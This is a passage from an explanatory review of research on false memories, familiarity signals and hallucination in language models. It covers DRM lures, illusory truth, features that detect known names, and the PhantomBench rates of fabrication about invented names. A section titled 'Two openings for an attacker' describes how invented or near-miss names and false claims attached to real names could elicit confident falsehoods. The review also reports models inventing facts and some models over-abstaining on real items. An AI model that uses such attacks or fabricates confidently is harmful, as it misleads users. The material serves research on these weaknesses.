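The feeling-of-knowing score was 0.490 higher after related words than after unrelated ones, but this difference overstates the effect of familiarity. Compared with no text at all, unrelated words lowered the score by 0.415, while related words raised it by only 0.075. Related words also raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, so some increase in confidence was justified.

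The incorrect related sentences are better evidence of context-induced familiarity. They raised the feeling of knowing by 0.173 compared with no text, while accuracy fell by 1.1 points. They also produced more confidence than correct sentences did, although accuracy was 11.3 points lower. The filter may partly explain this, because it removed texts that contained the right answer but not those that contained a wrong one, so only incorrect sentences could supply an answer.

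Unrelated text caused the opposite mistake. After unrelated words, the model answered slightly more questions correctly than with no text, but its average feeling of knowing was only 0.184. The score seems to have tracked how well the text matched the question more closely than whether the model could answer it.

These results all come from one model, a version of Qwen2.5 7B that Fu and colleagues trained to judge what it could answer. They did not run the same test on a matched model without that training, so the training may have made the model sensitive to surrounding text. The experiment shows that related falsehoods can affect a model's feeling of knowing, but not how common this is among models.

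Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern with no added text. They sampled sixteen answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions where all sixteen were wrong. When the wrong answers were scattered, the average feeling of knowing was 0.41. When at least 80% of them agreed, it was 0.81. Only 31 questions had that much agreement, and the overall correlation was modest, at 0.24. Still, the result is a reason for caution about systems that treat agreement between repeated answers as a sign of knowledge.

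### Repeated claims

A model might show the illusory truth effect, rating repeated statements as truer, or it might give higher ratings of every kind to anything it has seen before. Psychologists call the second pattern a mere exposure effect, after the finding that people come to like things they encounter repeatedly. Researchers can't tell the two patterns apart if they collect only truth ratings.

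Lewis Griffin and colleagues ran the first test of illusory truth on a language model in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023). They used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The model rated repeated statements as truer, but repetition had no significant effect on how interesting, important or positive it rated them.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) asked whether this holds for newer models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the other fifteen appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated post and three new claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings of 100 statements from four models. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated claims than new ones.

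| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than any other rating. Qwen shows a mere exposure effect, since its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama rated repeated claims as very slightly truer but lower on every other measure. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change reliably, and it rated repeated claims as less interesting.

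The verdict on Gemma is less secure than it looks. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts a statement's rating after repetition, r′, from its rating when new, r:

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt.

The offset is the change for a statement with a neutral rating of 4, and the tilt is how much that change depends on the original rating. For Gemma's truth ratings, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. For its importance ratings, they were 0.882 and −0.550. (These figures are for a temperature of 1, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.)

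By this formula, repetition raises a neutral statement's rating by about 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so it has no special effect on truth. A statement that starts at 2 gains 1.60 for truth and 1.98 for importance. Gemma's truth ratings rose more on average, but judging by the formula, this seems to depend on which statements the researchers chose. Claims with low initial ratings gained most on both scales, which is a problem if they deserved those ratings.

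The experiment also compares claims the model had seen five times with claims it had never seen. The model never rated the posts that appeared once, so the experiment cannot show whether five appearances had more effect than one. Differences between the surrounding feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the statements themselves. Repetition, the kind of rating and the choice of model together accounted for about 6%.

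These were small models, and the instruction to act like a social media user may have led some of them to imitate human credulity. The safest conclusion is that seeing a claim several times makes some models rate it as truer, and that results from one model don't reliably predict results from another.

### Is it memory if the model can reread the list?

The main objection to these experiments is that a model with the list in its context doesn't have to remember anything. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with every earlier word in the context. Asked whether "sleep" was on the list, the model can in effect look through the list for it, whereas Roediger and McDermott's students had to answer without the list in front of them.

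The Claude agent kept its memory as written notes, which it revised each simulated night after reading the day's conversations. Zou argues that the agent had no false memories in the DRM task because it could not read back a word it had never written down.

The objection explains the DRM results well, but the other results are still relevant. GPT-4.1 could reread all 980 pairs and still accepted many recombinations, so a model that can look something up won't necessarily do so reliably. A chatbot reading a retrieved page also has the text in its context, just as the models in these experiments did. The objection matters most if someone takes the results as evidence about parametric knowledge, which a model relies on when asked about an invented festival.

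One way to test the objection is to remove the model's ability to reread. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. Hybrid models carry earlier text forward in two ways: attention layers keep a separate record of every earlier word, and recurrent layers compress all the text so far into a fixed-size summary. The researchers had a model read a text, deleted either the record or the summary, and then asked a question.

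With only the attention record, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up particular items. With only the summary, their accuracy fell to zero, even for short lists, though they still had some information about what the words were like.

The researchers then gave the models a list that included "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether it contained "sleep". The models correctly answered no when they had the attention record, but they accepted related words that weren't on the list much more often when they had only the summary. They rarely accepted unrelated words, so they were not just answering yes to everything.

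Recombined words had the same effect. After a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only the summary accepted "sunlight", like the people who falsely remembered "blackbird". The models rarely accepted it when the list contained only one of the two parts. The summary apparently preserved the parts but not which ones belonged together.

This is the best evidence that language models can make DRM errors as people do, and that exact lookup normally prevents them. But models don't normally lose half of their record of a text, and the disruption may have caused some of the errors. Afendulev and colleagues tried to rule this out by combining the attention record of one text with the summary of another, so that neither part was missing. In at least 99% of cases, the models took facts from the first text and replied in the language of the second. This result supports the general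 division between the two parts, but the experiment didn't test for false memories.

A much simpler system also accepts lures when it judges by similarity alone. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They converted the 24 published DRM lists and counted a test word as recognised if it was similar enough to the studied words. With the threshold set just high enough to reject every unrelated word, the system still accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%).

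Ray Barman and colleagues emphasise how close this is to a human rate of about 55%. But that figure is how often Roediger and McDermott's students recalled the lures in their second experiment, and the students recognised considerably more of them. A different threshold would also have given a different figure. The sounder finding is that lures are about as close in meaning to the list as the listed words are, so a system that judges only by closeness of meaning will confuse the two. Checking whether the exact word was on the list would remove the errors.

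Written notes don't protect an agent against false details that get into them. In the main part of Zou's experiment, the agent went through ten simulated days of conversation, and Zou corrupted some of the transcript before each nightly revision. In one condition, he replaced passages with text from *Moby-Dick* or scattered words from the novel among them. In another, he mostly changed one or two details to plausible but wrong ones, such as "peaches" to "cherries" in a question about which US state produces the most.

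When Zou corrupted 40% of the messages with text from *Moby-Dick*, the agent answered about 76% of the questions correctly at the end, the same as without corruption. Its notes from one of these runs contained 112 remarks marking content as corrupted, and no text from the novel. When the corruption consisted of plausible details instead, the share of correct answers fell to 60%, and the notes from one run contained only one such remark.

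The agent made these errors even when the correct answer was still available. For some questions, Zou had corrupted one message that contained the answer but left another intact. The agent answered 79% of these questions correctly when the corruption was text from *Moby-Dick*, and 40% when it was a plausible false detail. Only the plausible details got into the agent's memory as fact.

### When the material is in the weights

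To test what a model stores in its parameters, researchers have to train it on the studied material. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing them each sentence one to three times. He then paired each studied sentence with a new one and compared how predictable each was to the model, taking greater predictability as a sign of familiarity.

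Almost all the models were highly accurate after seeing the sentences once, and nearly perfect after seeing them two or three times. They could distinguish a studied sentence from its paraphrase, and even from a copy with "duty" in place of "obligation". A model that had stored only the gist should have failed at this. So models can retain exact wording from training, at least for a while. When Orhan continued training on news articles, the models' ability to complete the studied sentences dropped sharply within about ten updates, but recognition lasted much longer.

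Some of the accuracy may come from a preference for natural sentences. A paraphrase or a substituted word can make a sentence less natural, so a model might prefer the original without having studied it. That preference cannot explain why the models also did very well on strings of random words, because Orhan made the studied and new strings in the same way.

Choosing between two sentences is also easier than judging one alone, because a model can rate the studied sentence as more familiar and still rate both as familiar enough to accept. A user who asks about the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival gives the model no real festival to compare it with. Orhan's models were old and had at most 13 billion weights.

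In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) added repeated false claims to language models' training data. They paired well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, with plausible falsehoods, such as that they hit a ball. They wrote both versions in many styles, including news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts, and continued training four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 subjects.

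When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and exceeded 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers stayed around 25% to 35%, so the models did not become noticeably more uncertain as false answers replaced true ones. Their answers about individual facts tended to change suddenly after long periods of stability. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after only about 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words.

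Churina and colleagues compare this with the illusory truth effect, but the comparison is loose. In the human experiments, people only see a statement again. Here, the models learned a false answer through the same kind of training that had taught them the true one. A higher proportion of false texts also meant fewer true ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repeating a falsehood from that of repeating the truth less often. It does show that a plausible claim can replace knowledge a model already had, which is more serious than filling a gap in its knowledge.

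Neither experiment asks a model about a lure or a recombined pair after training. A closer test would train a model on invented pairs, such as festivals and their founders, and later ask, without the pairs in the context, whether a founder started a festival that had been paired with a different founder. False acceptances should become more common as each name appears in more of the training pairs if GPT-4.1's errors reflect how models store associations in general, but not if the errors come from searching a long context.

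## How does a network signal that it recognises a name?

Before a chatbot writes the first word of an answer about the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, its internal activity may show whether it treats the name as familiar. Researchers have found activity that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones very well, but it is less clear how models use this activity.

For each token, or piece of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network reads the list and adds to it. A single number on the list rarely means much by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the list in terms of features, which often correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular city or a positive sentiment. It approximates the list x as

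x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b,

where each d is a feature's direction (a fixed pattern of changes to the list), each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises activity, so almost every feature is at zero for any one token. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, use a dictionary of 131,072 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 30 active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

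### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to known or unknown names. They sorted about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether Gemma 2 could recall facts about them. They then read the network's activity at the last token of each name, by which point it had processed the whole name.

For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

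separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

A feature that responded to 90% of known names and 15% of unknown ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two rates. To find features for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that worked for names in general, so they ranked each feature by its worst score across the four types of entity. A feature that responded only to famous basketball players would score badly on cities and therefore rank low. They also discarded features that were active on more than 2% of random text.

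The best features were in the middle layers, and they also worked on names outside the four types. For example, the known-name feature responds to "Dropbox" and the unknown-name feature to the invented "Myroskian Sea". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these songs and the known-name features less often, so the features do not just detect names that sound made up.

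A single feature still makes many mistakes. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two main features from Gemma 2 2B on 800 names that had not been used to select them. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known-name feature and 0.745 for the unknown-name feature.

### Turning the features up and down

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect answers by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the network's list of numbers:

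x_new = x + αd.

They chose an α of 400 to 550, which made the addition about twice as large as the list itself. They made this addition at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally refused some of 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of them and also decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

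The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. Their features also affected the chat model, so the later training that teaches a model to refuse probably reuses a distinction the model has already learned.

The effect of steering doesn't change smoothly as α increases. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. With α at 400, it responded that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 600 it was again unable to give his birthplace.

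The features may also affect whether the model retrieves facts. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, move information about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even for known names.

A model has nothing to retrieve for an invented name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's internal activity for pairs of names and translates the difference into words. In a comparison of Everest with an invented mountain called Silverhorn, Everest yields "Nepal, Tibet, Himalaya", while Silverhorn yields generic numbers such as 1100 and 1200. For fictional entities in general, the method finds only fragments of the name. This suggests that when a model invents an answer, it fills a gap with something typical rather than drawing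 on a stored false memory of the entity.

### A default refusal that recognition suppresses

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe how recognising a name might control whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, refuses to answer. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features, and traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing features in that model.

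The main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, Haiku continued with pickleball. This is reasonable for a system trained to continue text, because a sentence like that normally ends with a sport. Given the same question in a chat, Haiku output an apology and a statement that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

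In the chat version, features for sports push the model to name a sport, while the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features that push it to apologise. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" group, so the model apologises.

A question about Michael Jordan activates the same default refusal, but features associated with Jordan also activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, so the model can answer "Basketball". On this account, the model needs no special mechanism to invent things, because it declines to answer only until recognition of the name switches the refusal off.

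To test the account, Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

### Recognising the person without knowing the fact

The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but has not learned the fact it is asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Haiku said that it could not confidently name a paper.

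Several of the features that responded to Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the refusal. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. When the researchers substantially reduced these features in the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

Karpathy's name was therefore familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model apparently couldn't recall one of his papers. What else the model had learned about him made the error more convincing. Someone who knew only that Karpathy works on deep learning would find the answer plausible and might not check it.

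Lindsey and colleagues studied this one example carefully, and they acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change features far beyond their original activity to get interesting effects. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was also not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, although it should have been under the simple version of the account. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

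### Detecting a name is not the same as using the signal

A large enough change to a feature can affect a model's behaviour through routes that the model does not normally use. Che and Li investigated this problem. To test whether the model relies on a feature, they set the feature only to values that occur with ordinary questions.

They first confirmed the published result. On 400 questions about unknown names, strong steering with Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. On 400 new questions, they instead set the feature to a high but normal value at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it to the extreme value that steering reaches raised abstention by 12.0 points, a smaller effect than that of the published steering, which also changes the tokens after the name.

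Another test used 148 matched pairs of questions, each with one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. Che and Li copied a feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question and measured how much of the gap this reproduced. They then copied the known-name value into the unknown-name question and measured how much of the gap this removed.

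They ran the same test on a broader signal, the average difference between the network's activity on known and unknown names, also using 400 pairs with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Signal | Gap reproduced | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, average difference | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 89% | 7% |

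Neither single feature had any effect reliably different from zero. The unknown-name feature reproduced 12% of a 27.7-point gap, or about 3.4 points. The average difference had much larger effects, but the two models showed opposite patterns. In Llama, adding the unknown-name value to a question about a known name produced almost as much abstention as a real unknown name did. Removing it from a question about an unknown name made little difference, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

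An experiment with aliases had a similar result. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying all of the network's activity from the common name recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. The features are therefore good indicators of recognition, but a much wider set of activity seems to determine whether and how the model answers.

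An informal test of Lindsey and colleagues' account, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, is harder to interpret. In a sentence about Michael Batkin, it boosted all 4,697 features that were active for "Michael Jordan" but not "Michael Batkin". The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5% at double strength but fell to 1.6% at five times normal strength. Many of these features presumably represent Jordan or basketball, so the result does not isolate recognition. Removing 106 features shared by several famous names did less damage than removing random features, but the random set was about five times as large, at 535 features. The test does support one part of the account, since the base model showed no default refusal, which suggests that chat training adds it.

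A network can even detect a fake name perfectly without using the information to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) identifies a direction that separates fake entities from real ones without error, but activity in that direction makes refusal words slightly less likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was almost certain to begin by repeating "Nor", and removing the detection signal hardly changed this. Someone monitoring the signal from outside could still catch the fake name.

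A model's activity just before it responds can also show whether it is about to refuse. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained classifiers to distinguish upcoming refusals from wrong answers. The classifiers beat the best prediction from the question alone by 7.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage on the same questions was too small to be reliable.

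Pushing Qwen's activity towards refusal changed the opening words of most wrong answers, but only about a third became full refusals. The others went back to answering. Kazei got the same result by forcing the opening words. Pushing the activity away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers and did not change correct answers. The activity therefore seems to control how the reply begins more than whether the model can retrieve the fact.

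All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after the end of its training data, and nearly every such question named a year. Qwen refused none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. A recent date seems to have prompted refusals more than ignorance did, so Qwen would probably not refuse a question about an invented festival with no recent date attached.

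### The Bielik study

Bielik, a family of Polish language models, shows the widest gap between recognition and behaviour. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. The invented names were plausible in Polish and roughly as long as the famous ones.

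Brzezinka measured how concentrated the network's activity was at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. If a is the activity of one neuron, its share of the total is p = a² / (sum of all a²), and the concentration is the sum of all the p². Four equally active neurons give 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, while a single active neuron gives 1. Activity tends to be more spread out when the name is unfamiliar. Entropy is another way to measure this concentration.

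For each model and subject, the better of these two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking odd. Choosing the best layer and measure inflates these scores, but not by nearly enough to explain them. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole selection, the AUROC rarely exceeded about 0.71.

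The table shows the results for athletes. The last two columns give how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five answers. The strict judge also failed some answers that were cut off, while the lenient one accepted harmless omissions.

| Model | Famous or invented (AUROC) | Famous or obscure (AUROC) | Obscure or invented (AUROC) | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient |
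|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 | 6 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 | 16 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 | 24 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 | 33 |

The signal was much worse at distinguishing obscure athletes from invented ones. For the smallest model, the AUROC was 0.699, no better than shuffled labels can produce. The signal is still useful for deciding when to look something up, because the model needs help with both kinds of name, but it can't establish that a person does not exist.

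Despite this information, the models almost never abstained. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about people who were obscure or invented. In total, the models refused twice and hedged once. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one.

The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged the models from admitting ignorance, but abstaining was still possible. With the same prompt, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference between Gemma and Bielik probably comes from how the developers trained the models to respond, since Bielik's internal activity already contained the information.

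Recognising a person was also a poor guide to whether a model knew facts about them. The smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones nearly perfectly, but described none of the famous ones with full accuracy. It often identified the person correctly and then added a false achievement. Larger models gave much more accurate descriptions, but the familiarity signal had little room to improve.

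Brzezinka then looked only at famous athletes and asked whether activity before the answer could show which answers would be right. A classifier trained on the largest model's activity reached an AUROC of 0.93, but that comparison included only nine athletes whose answers counted as wrong. For the smallest model, under a more lenient definition of correctness, the AUROC was 0.58, lower than with shuffled labels. The study did not find a reliable signal of correctness, but with only 42 athletes, it can't rule out a useful one.

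Comparing several answers to the same question looked more promising, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 for the three larger models. But this test included the obscure and invented athletes, so the method could have scored well partly by separating famous people from the rest. The result doesn't show that agreement between answers can identify the errors about famous athletes.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that predicting whether the model would answer correctly was harder than detecting known names. Their best feature for predicting correctness had an AUROC of 0.732 on questions the model chose to answer. This feature was separate from those for known and unknown names, and responded to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

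### Two openings for an attacker

These findings suggest two ways to get a confident falsehood from a model. An attacker can invent a name that the network wrongly treats as known, such as the Melbourne festival, so that it suppresses the refusal and guesses. Or the attacker can attach a false claim, such as the 1887 Copenhagen Accords, to a name that the network correctly recognises. A better detector of invented names would help only against the first method.

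The Karpathy example shows why a real name is useful to an attacker, although the question contained no false claim. Adding a plausible but false paper title to the question might make the error more likely, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test that.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to separate real names from invented ones in Bielik and three other models, using names that varied widely in popularity. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.859 to 0.934, but classifiers given only the spelling still reached 0.786. This suggests that an attacker could make invented names harder to detect by copying the spelling patterns of real names more closely.

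Near-miss names, which are famous names with small changes, are the closest thing to a test with names designed to fool the model. Ferrando and colleagues show that the unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", which is encouraging, but these examples don't give an error rate. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tests near misses by asking models whom they recognise. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched 66.0% of the altered names to the real person, but claimed to know only 5.1% of wholly invented names. The test does not measure internal activity, and matching "Joordan" to Jordan may be sensible spelling correction.

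None of these experiments searched for names that raise the familiarity signal. A direct test would generate thousands of plausible festival names, rank them by the strength of that signal in an open model, and then ask the model about the highest and lowest. If the highest-ranked names drew more confident answers, an attacker could use the open model to choose fabrications and try them on other models. Che and Li's results suggest that searching for names that activate one feature would not be enough, because that feature has little effect at normal values. A search based on the broader signal, or on the model's actual answers, would be a stronger test.

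Further training can also change which names a model treats as familiar. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained finished chat models on invented documents, such as news articles and company messages, that described an AI system with a particular hidden behaviour. They then asked the models questions about unrelated names, such as whether "Tavoxidine" is real or fictional.

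Before this training, Qwen3 14B rated real entities as 87.4 points more likely to be real, on average, than made-up ones. Afterwards, the gap was only 31.4 points. The probability it gave to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3% to 53%. The gap measured by a classifier that read the network's internal activity also fell, from 30.0 points to 9.7, but most of that change came from real entities appearing less real.

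A few planted web pages might not have the same effect, because the researchers trained on many documents after the model had already learned to act as an assistant, whereas web pages usually enter training earlier. When they instead trained the base model and added the resulting changes to the chat model, Qwen still showed a difference of 69.7 points. The more immediate risk is that developers who train a finished chat model on synthetic documents could make it more willing to accept invented names that don't appear in those documents.

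## How often do invented names and terms draw confident answers?

A network can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer a question about it, so we can only measure how often invented names and terms draw confident answers from the answers themselves. In the largest test so far, the rate ranged from about 1% to 87%, depending on the model and the question.

That test is PhantomBench, which Jung and Gonen described in June 2026. Its 62,411 invented items include the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival. There are 36,901 terms, which name general concepts such as diseases or legal doctrines, and 25,510 entities, which name particular events, works or places.

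### Building a fabrication from real parts

To invent terms, Jung and Gonen split real words next to common beginnings and endings, then recombined the parts. For example, "glaciology" and "photosynthesis" might become "glacio-logy" and "photo-synthesis", and joining the first part of one to the last part of the other gives "glaciosynthesis". They then replaced half of the words in a real term, so "protein folding" could become "glaciosynthesis folding", which means nothing but could pass for a topic in biology. The replacement can also be an ordinary word from another real term, as in "hemophilia lymphoma" from the test set.

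To invent entity names, a program counts the word pairs and triples in real names of one type. Frequent ones, such as "Battle for" among historical events, become frames. Rarer words and phrases, such as "Wagner", fill the frames to make names like "Battle for Wagner".

Finally, Jung and Gonen check that the item doesn't exist by searching for it in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopedias. They try four styles of capitalisation and discard any item with even one exact match.

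Two people rated small samples of the invented items and of rare real ones on five-point scales. For plausibility, invented terms scored 3.9 and real ones 3.5, while invented entities scored 3.7 and real ones 4.3. Either difference could be due to chance. The invented entities were clearly less specific, though, scoring 2.6 against 3.6. The program keeps clumsy names like the "London Runway International Auto Fashion Show", so someone who chose fabrications by hand could probably fool models more often.

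### Results for six models

Jung and Gonen count every reply that does not abstain as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = replies that do not abstain / all replies.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies. On a sample of 120, it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

The researchers asked six open models whether each item exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. The table gives the hallucination rates, averaged over 17 sources of names and terms. Every source counts equally, although one medical source supplied almost half of the items.

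| Model | Exists? | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
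| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

How often invented names and terms draw confident answers depends more on the model than on the question. Gemma 3 invented answers ten times as often as Llama 3.1, although the two are similar in size. Gemma 3 also did far worse than its predecessor, Gemma 2, so newer models do not necessarily fabricate less.

On average, models were twice as likely to explain what an invented item means as to confirm that it exists. They can often reject an item when asked whether it exists, but go along with it when the question assumes it does. Llama 3.1 is an exception, as it wrongly confirmed 10.0% of the items but gave a date for only 1.4%.

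The date and place figures probably understate how often models accept a fabrication, because replies like "the festival has no single founding date" count as abstentions.

An abstention can also contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 contained specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 included something false. A user who reads that "entermolecule chemistry" is not a recognised term might reasonably trust what the model says next about real chemistry.

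### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Jung and Gonen tested other models on subsets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. Among Qwen3 models, the rate at which they gave a place for an invented entity fell from 33.3% at 1.7 billion weights to 16.1% at 14 billion, then rose to 43.1% at 32 billion. Among Llama models, the rate rose from 3.7% at 8 billion to 36.2% at 70 billion.

This may be because larger models have learned more associations that make a fabrication seem sensible. Similarly, people with stronger semantic memory had more false memories in the DRM task. But developers may also have trained the larger models to respond to users differently, and the test cannot separate these causes.

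Models that write out their reasoning before answering did well on direct questions but badly on the others. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B confirmed only 4.1% of the invented terms but gave a place for 72.7% of them. At the medium setting, it confirmed 2.4% and gave a place for 43.9%.

That improvement is doubtful, because Jung and Gonen scored only finished replies. At the medium setting, the model reached its output limit on most of the place questions and finished only 24.5% of them. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 finished nearly all its replies about meaning but still explained 67.0% of the invented terms. The results show that reasoning doesn't prevent these errors, but they don't show that it causes them, because none of the reasoning models had a counterpart that differed only in its reasoning training.

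Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed only 2.8% of invented terms but 29.3% of invented entities, and it explained the meaning of 35.0% of the invented terms.

Specialist training lowered the hallucination rate in one comparison and raised it in two. On invented medical terms, the average rate was 90.1% for Gemma 3 4B and 47.2% for its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B, but 66.8% for Mistral 7B and 76.0% for the medical model BioMistral. On invented legal terms, the rate was 63.8% for Mistral and 89.7% for the legal model SaulLM. A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a specialised model will be better at rejecting false terms from its own field.

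### The cost of caution

A model could get a perfect score on PhantomBench by refusing to answer anything. To check for this, Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about real items. Common items appeared in Dolma at least 500 times, and rare ones no more than 15 times.

Most models abstained much more on invented items than on common ones. But the three with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, also abstained more than most on common items. Their low rates are therefore partly due to a general tendency not to answer, like that of the distracted students in the false-fame experiments.

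Some refusals about common items are harmless. If someone asks where a widely used scientific term was discovered, the best reply may be that it has no single place of discovery. Such replies count as abstentions, and they made up a larger share of the abstentions for common items than for invented ones.

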